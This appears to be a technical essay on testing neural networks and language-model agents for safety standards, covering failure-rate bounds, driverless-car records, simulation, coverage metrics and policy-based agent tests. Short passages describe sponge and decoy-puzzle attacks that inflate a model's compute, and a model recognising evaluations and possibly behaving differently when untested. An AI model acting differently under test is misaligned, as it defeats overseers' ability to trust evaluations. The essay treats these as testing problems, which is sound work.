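Performance testing, as IEC 61508 uses the term, covers load, time and memory rather than accuracy. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 marks each of these checks as applicable to AI, without comment. The committee could have made a stronger claim for fixed feed-forward networks, because timing tests work better on them than on most ordinary programs.

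The running time of an ordinary program depends on which branches it takes and how often its loops repeat, so a tester has to hunt for the slow cases. In a feed-forward network, a layer with m inputs and k outputs performs m × k multiplications whatever the numbers are. Each of the aircraft networks has five inputs, six layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, which makes

5 × 50 + 5 × (50 × 50) + 50 × 5 = 13,000

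multiplications for every encounter, whether the other aircraft is dead ahead or far away. Memory use is fixed too. A few thousand timed runs on the target hardware under full load are therefore good evidence about all other runs.

A network's running time is only nearly constant. Other programs compete for memory, and chips slow down when they get hot. Some chips skip multiplications by zero, so an input that activates more neurons takes longer. The running time of the surrounding software can vary more than that of the network. For example, a pedestrian detector usually produces many overlapping boxes and then merges them, which takes longer for a crowded street than for an empty one.

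A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) per run. It adds each token to the text and runs again until it generates a marker that ends the answer, so nobody knows in advance how many runs an answer will take. The model also compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the text's length. The stored intermediate results grow with every token. An answer of 10,000 tokens needs 50 times as many runs as an answer of 200 tokens and about 2,500 times as many comparisons.

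The questions in the *First Exam* took people about a minute. At the highest settings that Kelly and colleagues tried, Google's Gemini 4 Argon used an average of 1,838 reasoning tokens per question, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen used 13,775. In 2% of attempts, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 reached its output limit before answering. Such a limit guarantees a maximum running time, but it cuts off some slow attempts before they produce an answer, so improving performance in the standard's sense can lower it in the machine-learning sense.

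Attackers can make the slow cases much slower. In *Sponge Examples* (2021), Shumailov and colleagues searched for inputs that make a model run as long as possible, repeatedly keeping the slowest candidates and mutating them. Microsoft's online translation service normally answered in about a millisecond but took six seconds on such an input. Image classifiers were barely affected because they run a fixed number of steps. Kumar and colleagues (2025) later showed in *OverThink* that decoy puzzles hidden in a document can make a reasoning model generate many times more tokens while its answer still looks normal. Response times measured on ordinary traffic therefore don't show how slow a text generator can get, so the tester has to search for slow inputs or enforce a limit.

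### From clean runs to a failure rate

The earlier figure of 300 clean runs for a failure probability below 1% is one case of a general rule. At 95% confidence, the bound is the failure probability p at which n independent tests would have only a 5% chance of all succeeding:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.1%. At 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n instead of 3/n. The 95% describes the testing procedure, which would give a clean record less than 5% of the time to a component that fails more often than 3/n.

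The calculation still works if the network fails one or two tests. With one failure in n tests, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, and with two, to about 6.3/n. For 3,000 tests, those bounds are 0.16% and 0.21%. The bounds apply only to the network tested, so if the developer retrains it to remove a failure, the test count starts again at zero.

An annex of the IEC standard applies the bound to existing software with a record of use. For a function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, it sets the number of failure-free demands at 3,000 for SIL 2, 30,000 for SIL 3 and 300,000 for SIL 4. A network that classifies a thousand images per second can process 300,000 in five minutes. Most of the effort goes into collecting 300,000 independent images from the conditions of use and labelling them correctly.

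Covering the input space instead would take far more tests. In the same annex's example, a shutdown depends on two variables, and checking its threshold to within 1% of each variable's range takes 100², or 10,000, evenly scattered tests. By the same rule, the five inputs of the aircraft networks would require ten billion tests, and the 150,528 inputs of an image classifier would require more than any computer could run.

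The 3/n bound avoids this problem, but it does not show which inputs cause the failures. A detector with a failure probability of 0.1% may miss one pedestrian in a thousand more or less at random, or it may miss every person in a wheelchair, if such people appear in fewer than one test image in a thousand.

### Why very low rates stay out of reach

For software that runs continuously, the bound after t hours without a failure is 3/t failures per hour. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in 10⁹ hours, the strictest end of SIL 4, therefore requires 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 34 years.

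In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA made the classic case that testing cannot confirm very low failure rates in a practical amount of time. They took an aviation target of one failure in 10⁹ ten-hour flights, which is one failure in 10¹⁰ hours on average. If a system just meets that target, the expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

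An obvious remedy is to test faster than real time. The expected test time is R·K·t/P, where R is the time one test takes, K is the number of inputs per hour of operation, t is the length of the mission and P is the target probability. A flight controller that handles ten inputs per second, at a tenth of a second per test, needs the full 1.14 million years. With one input a day and the same time per test, 1.3 years would be enough. Butler and Finelli thought this exception had little practical use, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input. It may matter more for learned components, such as a network that is used once a day but answers in milliseconds, as long as the tester can judge the answers equally quickly.

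Another hope was to extrapolate from the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers test it and fix each bug they find. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. A straight line on a logarithmic scale fits these data well. Extending the line to the aviation target implies that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. A neural network doesn't even have separate bugs to remove, since retraining changes the weights throughout.

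Redundancy would greatly reduce failures if separately written versions of a program failed independently. Suppose three teams each write a version and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, at least two fail together on about three inputs in 10¹². But Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs and saw far more joint failures than independent failures would produce. Even a test with no joint failures would not show that a system is reliable enough for an airliner, because one joint failure every ten million hours would be far too many but would most likely not appear in a century of testing.

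Trained networks show the same tendency to fail together. In one group of four near-identical questions about spatial relations, Kelly and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 models, from three competing companies, failed the same version. The models failed that version in 78 of 108 attempts, and failed the other three versions 11 times in total. The questions are a biased sample, because the researchers kept only those that at least one model had got wrong. Even so, a majority vote among these models would have got that version wrong.

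Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit with a different argument in their 1993 paper on validating ultra-high dependability. If an observer starts out knowing almost nothing about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving a further s hours is t/(t + s). After a thousand hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another thousand is only 50%, and to be 90% sure of the next thousand, the observer needs to have seen nine thousand. Anyone who claims much more than this must have had strong reasons for confidence before the test began. Littlewood wrote in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels that can be claimed with scientific justification "are relatively modest".

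Standards for critical software therefore regulate how people develop it more than what it does. *The Use of Formal Methods*, which relies on both 1993 papers, objects that nobody has reliably shown that a good process causes a good product. This is a fair objection, and advocates of proof start from it. But testing is still useful for many systems, because it can demonstrate failure rates of one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand, which many learned components have not yet reached.

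### What 271 million driverless miles can support

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12 years to cover the first distance and 400 years to cover the second.

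By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. At the 2013 national rate for human drivers, that distance would result in about three deaths, so even a record without any deaths would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that the cars do no worse. The mileage is therefore not yet enough to establish whether they cause fewer deaths. The national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes rural roads and motorways.

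Injuries are far more common, and the record on them is strong. Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. Such pairs of figures give the approximate number of crashes. The last column below gives the 95% confidence range, allowing only for chance and taking the human rates as exact.

| Crashes with | Expected of human drivers | Waymo cars | Reduction | Range |
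|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,026 | about 185 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployment | about 435 | about 78 | 82% | 78–86% |
| Serious injury or worse | about 58 | about 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large, even with only three serious crashes in the last row. It is still unclear whether the comparison is fair. According to an earlier version of its safety page, Waymo takes its human crash rates from surface streets, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that its cars drive only on urban roads it has already mapped.

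The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, independently compared the crash rates of Waymo's robotaxis and human drivers. It used about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and 222 billion human miles from the same places and years, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for the robotaxis and 4.06 for human drivers. In Austin, however, the robotaxis had the higher rate. The driverless total for all the cities is only about 64 crashes, so the Austin result may well be noise, but it may also reflect a real weakness that the average conceals.

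*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the institute calls the data promising but narrow. Insurers want claims data on crash frequency, causes and repair costs before they price automated miles differently.

IEC sets stricter conditions for counting past operation as evidence than the public debate does. The software must be the identical version, the inputs must follow a similar pattern, and the operator must have an effective system for reporting failures. The Waymo miles accumulated over several years while the company kept changing its software. Strictly, they are evidence about a series of versions and about how the company develops and runs its cars. They are weaker evidence about the version on the road today, and weaker still about how it would perform in a city with snow.

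The road record also falls far short of the 10⁹-hour target. At an average of 20 miles per hour, 271 million miles take about 13.6 million hours, less than half a percent of the three billion hours required. Simulators can add miles much faster, but those miles can substitute for road miles only to the extent that the simulation resembles real driving.

### Tests that resemble use

The 3/n bound holds only if the tests follow the same distribution as the inputs the network receives in use. A difference between the two, called distribution shift, can change the failure rate even if the network doesn't change. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 5% at night. If 5% of the test images were taken at night, the measured rate is 0.345%. For a taxi that does half its driving at night, the rate is 2.55%, about seven times the measured rate.

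A tester who knows the real mix of conditions can correct for this by weighting the results, but only for conditions that the tests include. Each subgroup also needs its own bound. If 3,000 tests produce no failures and 150 of them took place at night, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% overall but 2% at night.

Benchmarks often differ from everyday use on purpose. Kelly and colleagues wrote questions that are easy for people and kept those that at least one model in a trial panel got wrong. Because of this selection, the best score, 97.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, probably underestimates how often that model answers everyday easy questions correctly. The benchmark is better suited to comparing models and finding their weaknesses than to estimating everyday accuracy.

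The scoring rule must also detect failures. Kelly and colleagues used another language model to grade the answers, and an audit found that about 3% of the answers marked wrong might have been defensible. The audit did not cover answers marked right, so it could not find wrong answers that the grader had accepted. Human raters also make mistakes. Individually, they were right 90.8% of the time on the questions included in the benchmark. Testing for a failure rate of one in a million is pointless if even one in a thousand answers is scored incorrectly.

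### Independence and consistency

At 30 frames per second, 3,000 frames from a single drive cover 100 seconds and perhaps a dozen pedestrians, so they are not 3,000 independent tests. Running the same photograph through a fixed classifier a second time adds no information, because the answer will be the same.

Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so their answers can vary between attempts, and a single attempt is little evidence of consistency. Kelly and colleagues made six attempts at every question. If five of the six are right, the single-attempt score is 83%, but the chance that four attempts drawn at random from the six are all right is 33%, because only five of the 15 possible sets of four exclude the wrong answer. The benchmark's main score is stricter still, counting only cases in which all four attempts at each of four closely related questions are right.

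| Model | Single try | All sixteen right | All sixteen, if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The last column is the single-try score multiplied by itself sixteen times. The measured scores are well above it because failures cluster on certain questions. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. Multiplying single-try scores to predict performance on a long task is therefore too pessimistic here, though it would be too optimistic to call a model reliable because of a 91% score. Opus trails Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when every attempt has to succeed.

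Clustering also weakens the 3/n bound. Sixteen attempts without a failure on four similar questions provide less evidence than sixteen on sixteen unrelated questions, so a tester who treats them as sixteen independent attempts will claim too low a failure rate.

### Tuning to the test, and recognising it

A clean test record is misleading if the developer used the same tests to choose the network. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 networks that each fail on 1% of inputs, and runs 300 tests on each. About 49 will pass every test by luck. The developer can then pick one of these and report 300 clean runs, although the network is no better than the rest. Milder versions of this happen whenever a team compares settings on its test set, or retrains after a failure and reruns the same tests.

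The remedy is to run fresh tests after the last change to the model. Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions, and 16 of the 18 models they tested came out after the questions were written. This protects the first round of results better than later ones, because companies will now choose between models with the benchmark in mind.

Finally, the component has to behave in use as it did in the test. A change of settings alone can prevent this. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score for sixteen right answers fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. The smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 44.7% at high effort and 8.0% with reasoning switched off. An operator who lowers the effort to meet a response-time limit can no longer rely on the accuracy measured at the higher setting.

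A harder problem arises if the component can tell a test from real use. Volkswagen programmed the software in its diesel engines to detect emissions tests and run cleaner during them. A language model can recognise tests without being programmed to. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the test report published with the model, records more signs that the model recognised evaluations, according to a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026. These signs do not prove that the model behaves worse when it detects no test. But if it refuses a dangerous request in all of 3,000 recognisable tests, the 0.1% bound on its failure rate applies only to recognisable tests, and 30,000 more of the same kind would not extend it to anything else. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real use. They can also measure failures in real use, as the driving record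 does, but those failures affect real people.

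## The case for model-based testing and when such tests are enough

Records of real use contain few rare and dangerous situations, and waiting for more would put people at risk. A tester can construct such situations instead, but must choose which ones to construct and know what the component should do in each, and a test model can help with both.

### Tests from a state machine

The controller of a factory robot in a fenced cell, for example, can be idle, running or tripped (somebody has opened the gate), and the motor is on only in the running state. Four events can occur, and a table listing the next state for each state and event is a complete test model.

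| Current state | Start button | Stop button | Gate opens | Reset key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle (motor off) | Running | Idle | Tripped | Idle |
| Running (motor on) | Running | Idle | Tripped | Running |
| Tripped (motor off) | Tripped | Tripped | Tripped | Idle |

Each of the twelve entries gives one test. A tool switches on the controller, which starts idle, and brings it into the state on the left by the shortest route. Pressing start leads to "running", and opening the gate leads to "tripped". The tool then triggers the event and checks the motor's state against the table. Because the motor is off in both "idle" and "tripped", every test ends with one more press of start, which turns the motor on from "idle" but not from "tripped". The whole set takes 32 events.

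Suppose a programmer has mistakenly let the stop button clear a trip. When the tool opens the gate and presses stop, the motor is off, as the table requires. When the tool then presses start, the motor turns on while somebody may be inside the cell, and the test fails.

If the controller has no more than three internal states, passing all twelve tests proves that it follows the table for event sequences of any length. The tests reveal three states that react differently, so there can't be any others, and they check where every transition leads. But a controller that counts starts and ignores the gate after the thousandth would also pass all twelve tests, and it has far more than three states. The table also has to be right. *Designing FSMs Specifications from Requirements with GPT 4.0* (2026) points out that more faults survive testing when the state machine is poor.

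For a pedestrian detector, a table of expected outputs would have to give the right answer for every image, so writing one would amount to building a perfect detector. Testers therefore model something they can describe: the scene in front of the camera, the range of valid inputs, or the behaviour the network has already learned. They then need another source for the test oracle.

### Modelling the scene

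Nobody has to label simulated images, because the tester already knows what is in each scene, for example a pedestrian ten metres ahead of the car. The tester can also judge the whole vehicle by a simple rule, such as keeping its distance from the pedestrian, without specifying how it should steer or brake.

*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) lists four levels at which engineers describe driving scenarios: functional, abstract, logical and concrete. A functional scenario is a sentence such as "a pedestrian hesitates while crossing", and an abstract scenario expresses such a sentence as formal constraints. A logical scenario gives a range for each quantity. A concrete scenario gives each quantity a single value, and a simulator can run it.

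In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) took one scenario from such a description to a real car. They wrote it in Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes and the probability of each variation. In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses. The pedestrian sets off after 7 to 15 seconds, walks 4 to 7 metres, hesitates for 1 to 3 seconds and walks on. The car ran Apollo 3.5, open-source driving software from Baidu that uses neural networks to detect obstacles in laser-scanner data. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

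A tool drew 1,294 concrete scenarios from these ranges and simulated them, and about 2% were unsafe. The researchers picked seven and repeated them on a test track in California with a real car and a pedestrian dummy.

| Result in simulation | Scenarios | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

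The car hit the dummy in one of the five unsafe runs in the top row. If the runs were independent, a difference this large between the top row and the other two would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Simulation was therefore a good way to choose what to try on the track. That is valuable because eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half day for about 25 runs. Fremont and colleagues report that 62.5% of unsafe test cases carried over to the track, but this is a percentage of runs, and those runs came from only two unsafe scenarios.

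Replaying the logs suggested why the car had failed. In four of the six unsafe runs, the planning software wavered between yielding and overtaking. In another, the car wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around it. In the sixth, which ended in the collision, the software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Measuring only the detector's accuracy would have missed the other five failures.

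The track runs also showed how far a simulation can be from reality. In one scenario, the minimum distance was 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres in one track run. In another, it ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. For four of the runs, the researchers reran the simulation with timings measured on the track and compared the car's simulated and real paths. They used the Skorokhod distance, which is the worst deviation between two timed paths and counts a second the same as a metre. The simulated paths differed from the real ones by 5 to 11 units on average. If the distance were small enough, engineers could conclude that a safety property that holds in simulation also holds on the track, but a deviation of five metres is too large for this when the safety margin is 2.5 metres.

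### Simulator fidelity and repeat runs

Results also differ between simulators. A low-fidelity simulator gives the driving software the exact positions of nearby objects and moves the car by simple geometry. A high-fidelity one generates camera images or laser data and computes the physics in detail. The low-fidelity version is faster but bypasses the learned perception, so it could not reproduce the failure that caused the track collision.

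Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, combined a fast simulator with a detailed one. They ran a sample of scenarios in both and trained a classifier to predict, from a scenario's settings, whether the two verdicts would agree. New scenarios ran in the fast simulator if agreement was likely and in the detailed one otherwise. In more than 27,000 test runs with two driving systems, this method found on average 2.1 times as many failures as detailed simulation alone found in the same time. Choosing the simulator at random did not give the same gains. The counts include only failures that the detailed simulator confirmed, and nobody tested those failures on a road.

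Even a single simulator can behave differently on two runs with identical settings, as *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports for CARLA, a widely used high-fidelity driving simulator. A study by Osikowicz and colleagues, summarised in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), found that a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky, meaning that the same test may pass once and fail the next time. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists some causes of flakiness for a mobile robot, including small variations in the neural network's response time and message delays. Each change in the robot's movement changes what it sees next, so tiny differences can grow.

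A scenario therefore has a failure rate rather than a fixed pass or fail result. If it fails in 20% of runs, a single run misses the problem four times out of five, and a 95% chance of seeing it requires 14 runs. The CARLA scenarios in *Using Causal Inference* took about 13 minutes on average, so 14 runs would take about three hours. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each scenario in several simulators, which can filter out failures peculiar to one of them but multiplies the computing time again.

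### Searching for the edge of correct behaviour

Any network fails on sufficiently strange inputs, so a failure is interesting only if the input could really occur. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) presents DeepJanus, a tool built around this idea. It looks for pairs of very similar inputs, one that the network handles correctly and one that it doesn't. These pairs mark the edge of correct behaviour, and the tester checks whether that edge runs through inputs the system ought to handle.

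Changing single pixels would produce many unrealistic images, so DeepJanus changes a model of the input. It describes a handwritten digit as a set of smooth curves and a road as a smooth line through control points. Moving a point bends the stroke or the road, and the tool then draws the new image or builds the new road in a simulator. An evolutionary search repeats this thousands of times. It keeps pairs of inputs that are close together and near the boundary between correct and incorrect behavior, and it favors pairs that differ from those already found.

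The researchers tested two versions of a lane-keeping network, a good one trained on 30 varied roads and a deliberately bad one trained on a single wavy road. A road counted as valid if its tightest curve had a radius of at least 47 feet, the minimum in American design guidelines for the car's speed of 15 mph. For the good network, only 1 of the 142 failure roads at the edge was valid, and its radius exceeded the minimum by less than five inches. For the bad network, 56 of 229 were valid.

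The results for digits were less reassuring, because even a classifier with excellent accuracy failed on many digits that people can read. The better classifier was right on 99.11% of ordinary test images and the worse one on 84.34%. For each classifier, Riccio and Tonella showed people 90 images it had misclassified. People read 82 of the worse classifier's images correctly and 69 of the better one's, although they felt less sure about the better one's images.

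For the good lane-keeping network, the test result is close to what a safety engineer wants to know, but it covers only one car at one speed on an empty road in clear weather.

### Extracting an automaton from the network

If nobody can write a state machine for a network, a program may be able to extract one from it. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav showed this in 2018 for recurrent networks, which process text one symbol at a time and update an internal state. Their program tests which strings the network accepts, builds the smallest state machine that fits the results, and looks for strings on which the two disagree. One of their networks recognised simplified email addresses and had made no errors on its test set, but the extraction soon found strings that it wrongly accepted, such as "25.net".

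Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder because they look back at all earlier tokens at every step. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get from a one-layer transformer to a weighted automaton, which is a state machine with a number on each transition. The automaton multiplies the numbers along each path and adds the products, so it can output a probability instead of just "accept" or "reject".

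The method fills in a table, called a Hankel matrix, with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the network's output for the row's beginning followed by the column's ending. If the network counted the letter "a", each entry would be the row's count plus the column's count, so two basic patterns would generate the whole table. The number of such patterns, called the rank, equals the number of states the automaton needs. A standard matrix calculation then gives the automaton's weights, and dropping the weakest patterns yields a smaller automaton with a bounded error.

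The difficulty is the size of the table. With two symbols and pieces of up to ten symbols, the table has 2,047 beginnings and as many endings, which gives about 4.2 million entries. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and pieces of up to two tokens, it has about 6 × 10^18 entries. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this problem and have not run the method on a real transformer.

Extracting a state machine from a record of what a system did is much easier. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) does this for language-model agents, programs in which a language model does a task by calling tools such as a search or a booking system. Building the machine from an agent's logs takes milliseconds, and on eight datasets the machines helped predict the agent's next step.

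An automaton from either source includes the system's mistakes, so it can't serve as the oracle. Testers can instead compare it with a separately written requirement, such as "no refund before an identity check". A program can check every path through a small automaton against that requirement, but the result applies to the network only as far as the automaton matches the network's behavior.

### Relations between outputs

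A tester who doesn't know the right output may still know how two outputs should relate. For a network that steers a car, adding rain to a picture of an empty road should leave the steering angle about the same, and mirroring the picture should change the angle's sign. Testers call such rules metamorphic relations. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes two tools that apply them to driving networks. DeepTest makes geometric changes to road images, and DeepRoad uses a second neural network to add rain or snow.

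Local robustness is a metamorphic relation that a verifier can prove for every small change to the pixels. Testing covers only the changes that somebody tries, but these can include changes that nobody could write as a formula, such as snowfall.

If a correct relation fails, at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but both may still be wrong if it holds. For example, a network that always steers straight ahead passes the rain test and the mirror test on every road. The relation can also be false for some inputs, such as a handwritten 6, which should not remain a 6 when turned upside down. Metamorphic relations are therefore useful for finding errors without labels, but they can't replace a sample of labelled cases.

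### When the tester can stop

The robot controller needed twelve tests because its table had twelve entries. A tester can similarly limit the number of tests for a scene model by dividing it into conditions. Suppose a team lists five kinds of pedestrian, four kinds of weather, four road types, four speed ranges and three light levels. That makes 960 combinations. If the team only needs to cover every pair of conditions at least once, 25 well-chosen tests are enough. Those tests might still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are combined, such as a wheelchair user in the rain at night.

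One clean test of a combination is also weak evidence, because each combination contains endlessly many different scenes. Bounding the failure rate at 1% in each of the 960 combinations takes about 300 clean runs per combination, or 288,000 in total. At 13 minutes per run, that would take one computer seven years, or a hundred computers 26 days. This is feasible for a manufacturer, and it would be enough for a system that is allowed to fail once in a hundred such encounters, provided that the simulator is realistic and the list leaves out nothing important. The strictest safety levels demand failure rates far lower than this many runs could establish.

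Researchers have also tried to use activity inside the network to decide when to stop testing. Testers of ordinary software measure code coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests execute. This is nearly useless for a feed-forward network, because any single input runs almost all of the code. In *DeepXplore*, Pei and colleagues (2017) proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. By this measure, 10,000 standard test images of digits covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, so there seemed to be plenty left for further tests to find.

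But unlike a line of code, which often handles a distinct case, a neuron usually helps handle many. In the two-neuron network used to explain verification, the single input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 activates both neurons and so gives 100% coverage, although the proof had to distinguish three cases.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher neuron coverage goes with finding more errors in eight networks. They modified two adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input to cause an error, so that the attacks also activated more neurons. They generated 2,095 test sets with over 200,000 images. Higher coverage correlated strongly with finding more errors in only 2 of 64 comparisons, and the correlation was negative in 33. Higher coverage also correlated with less natural images in 44 of 64 comparisons. One reason may be that an attack optimized for two goals achieves each less well.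 The results are therefore stronger evidence against generating tests to raise coverage than against measuring the coverage of existing tests.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had raised similar doubts, arguing that earlier successes came from the search for adversarial inputs rather than from coverage. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yang, Shi and colleagues re-examined work by Yan and colleagues that had also questioned whether coverage helps find errors.

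Defenders replied with better measures. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed NLC, which measures how widely the outputs of neurons vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) showed that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If a neuron gives +10 and −10 on two tests, the variance is 100, and adding two tests with +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had avoided this by ignoring tests that don't raise the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed it by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

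Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) compared seven coverage measures on language models from BERT to LLaMA-2 in *Antidote or Placebo?*. They altered sentences slightly and separated those that caused an error from those that didn't. The error-causing sentences added only 0.32% more coverage than the harmless ones, so nearly all of the increase came from the sentences being new. In BERT, 5,000 ordinary sentences already activated every neuron at the lowest threshold. Coverage was a better indicator of how varied a test set was, rising with the spread of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations.

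Neuron coverage is therefore a rough measure of variety and a poor reason to stop testing. A tester can try any situation left untested in a list of conditions, but an inactive neuron usually doesn't correspond to a situation the tester can identify. Kim and colleagues describe a compromise, Input Domain Coverage, for cases where nobody can list the conditions by hand. A separate network learns to summarise each input by a few numbers, and the tester counts how many combinations of their values the tests include. This measure correlates strongly with finding faults. But the network learns the summary from data, so the summary is unlikely to represent a kind of pedestrian missing from that data.

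### Agents that work under written rules

Some learned components have at least a partial model of correct behaviour. For example, a company that uses a language-model agent for customer service usually has a written policy, with rules such as "change a booking only for the person who made it". A tester can check whether the agent broke such a rule, even though nobody can specify the perfect reply to a customer.

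*AgenTest* (2026) builds a test model from such business rules and derives tests for each rule. To test the ownership rule, it creates a booking that belongs to someone else and has a simulated customer ask to change it. It found 89 bugs in agents that ran on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 121 in those that ran on Qwen-3.8-Flash, while three existing methods together found 26 and 49. Those methods start from typical tasks, in which a customer rarely asks about another person's booking. One of them, IntellAgent, found violations in 93 conversations with the DeepSeek agents, but in 70 of these the agent broke the same rule, which forbids stating information that neither the customer nor a tool has provided.

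This comparison counts each rule that the agent broke as a bug, so it favours a method designed to try every rule. It shows that task-based tests can leave many rules untested, but not that the extra bugs are as common in use as those the other methods found. Another benchmark, τ²-bench, scores a run mainly by the final state of the database, so it misses cases where the agent makes the right change before the customer has agreed to it.

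Where no written policy exists, a testing tool can map an agent's behavior by conversing with it. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses such a map to steer the agent into states where it may fail, but acknowledges that the map can't be used to judge correctness. For example, if the agent never checks who owns a booking, the map won't show that the check is missing. *AdaT²* (2026), a later method from the same line of work, gives each test a goal and failure criteria and uses a second language model to decide whether the agent met them. The second model serves as the test oracle, but it also makes mistakes.

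Measuring what the tests exercised is again easier than judging the result. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines tool coverage as the share of an agent's tools that the tests call, so tests that call 3 of 10 tools score 0.30. A tool counts as covered after a single call, even a trivial one.

*AgenTest* also misses some bugs that the task-based methods find. It tests one rule at a time, while a long task can bring several goals into conflict, such as when a customer wants a refund, a new booking and a discount in the same conversation. Testing every combination of rules would take many more conversations, because a policy with 100 rules has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, and each conversation needs several runs.

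## The case for interface testing and what it leaves unchecked

Testing an agent against every pair of rules in its policy takes thousands of conversations, but testers can find some failures without any. In a simple form of interface testing, a tester sends a negative refund or a date in the wrong format straight to the booking system and checks whether the system refuses it.

Different teams often build the parts on either side of an interface, and they may make different assumptions about what passes between them. A neural network doesn't reveal the mismatch, because it computes an output from whatever numbers it receives. Boundary checks also take little computation. Checking that the five inputs of an aircraft network lie within their ranges takes ten comparisons, whether the network has 300 neurons or 300 million.

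### From five inputs to a photograph

For the routine with four sensors and sixteen switches, IEC's levels of thoroughness required from a few dozen to about 280 trillion runs. The table below shows the same levels for an aircraft network, assuming each of its inputs can take 256 values, and for the image classifier with 150,528 inputs.

| Level | Runs for the aircraft network | Runs for the image classifier |
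|---|---|---|
| All inputs at their extremes together | 2, or 32 if lows and highs mix | 2, or a number with 45,000 digits |
| Each input at its extremes, the rest normal | 10 | 301,056 |
| Every value of each input, the rest normal | 1,280 | 38.5 million |
| Every combination | 1.1 trillion | A number with 362,500 digits |

The 301,056 runs take five minutes at a thousand images per second. "The rest normal" means that the other values come from one ordinary photograph, so each test image is that photograph with one colour value in one pixel set to 0 or 255. Real photographs already contain many such values. A failure would be alarming, but passing every run would be almost no evidence about any other photograph, and none of the test images shows a pedestrian in a new place.

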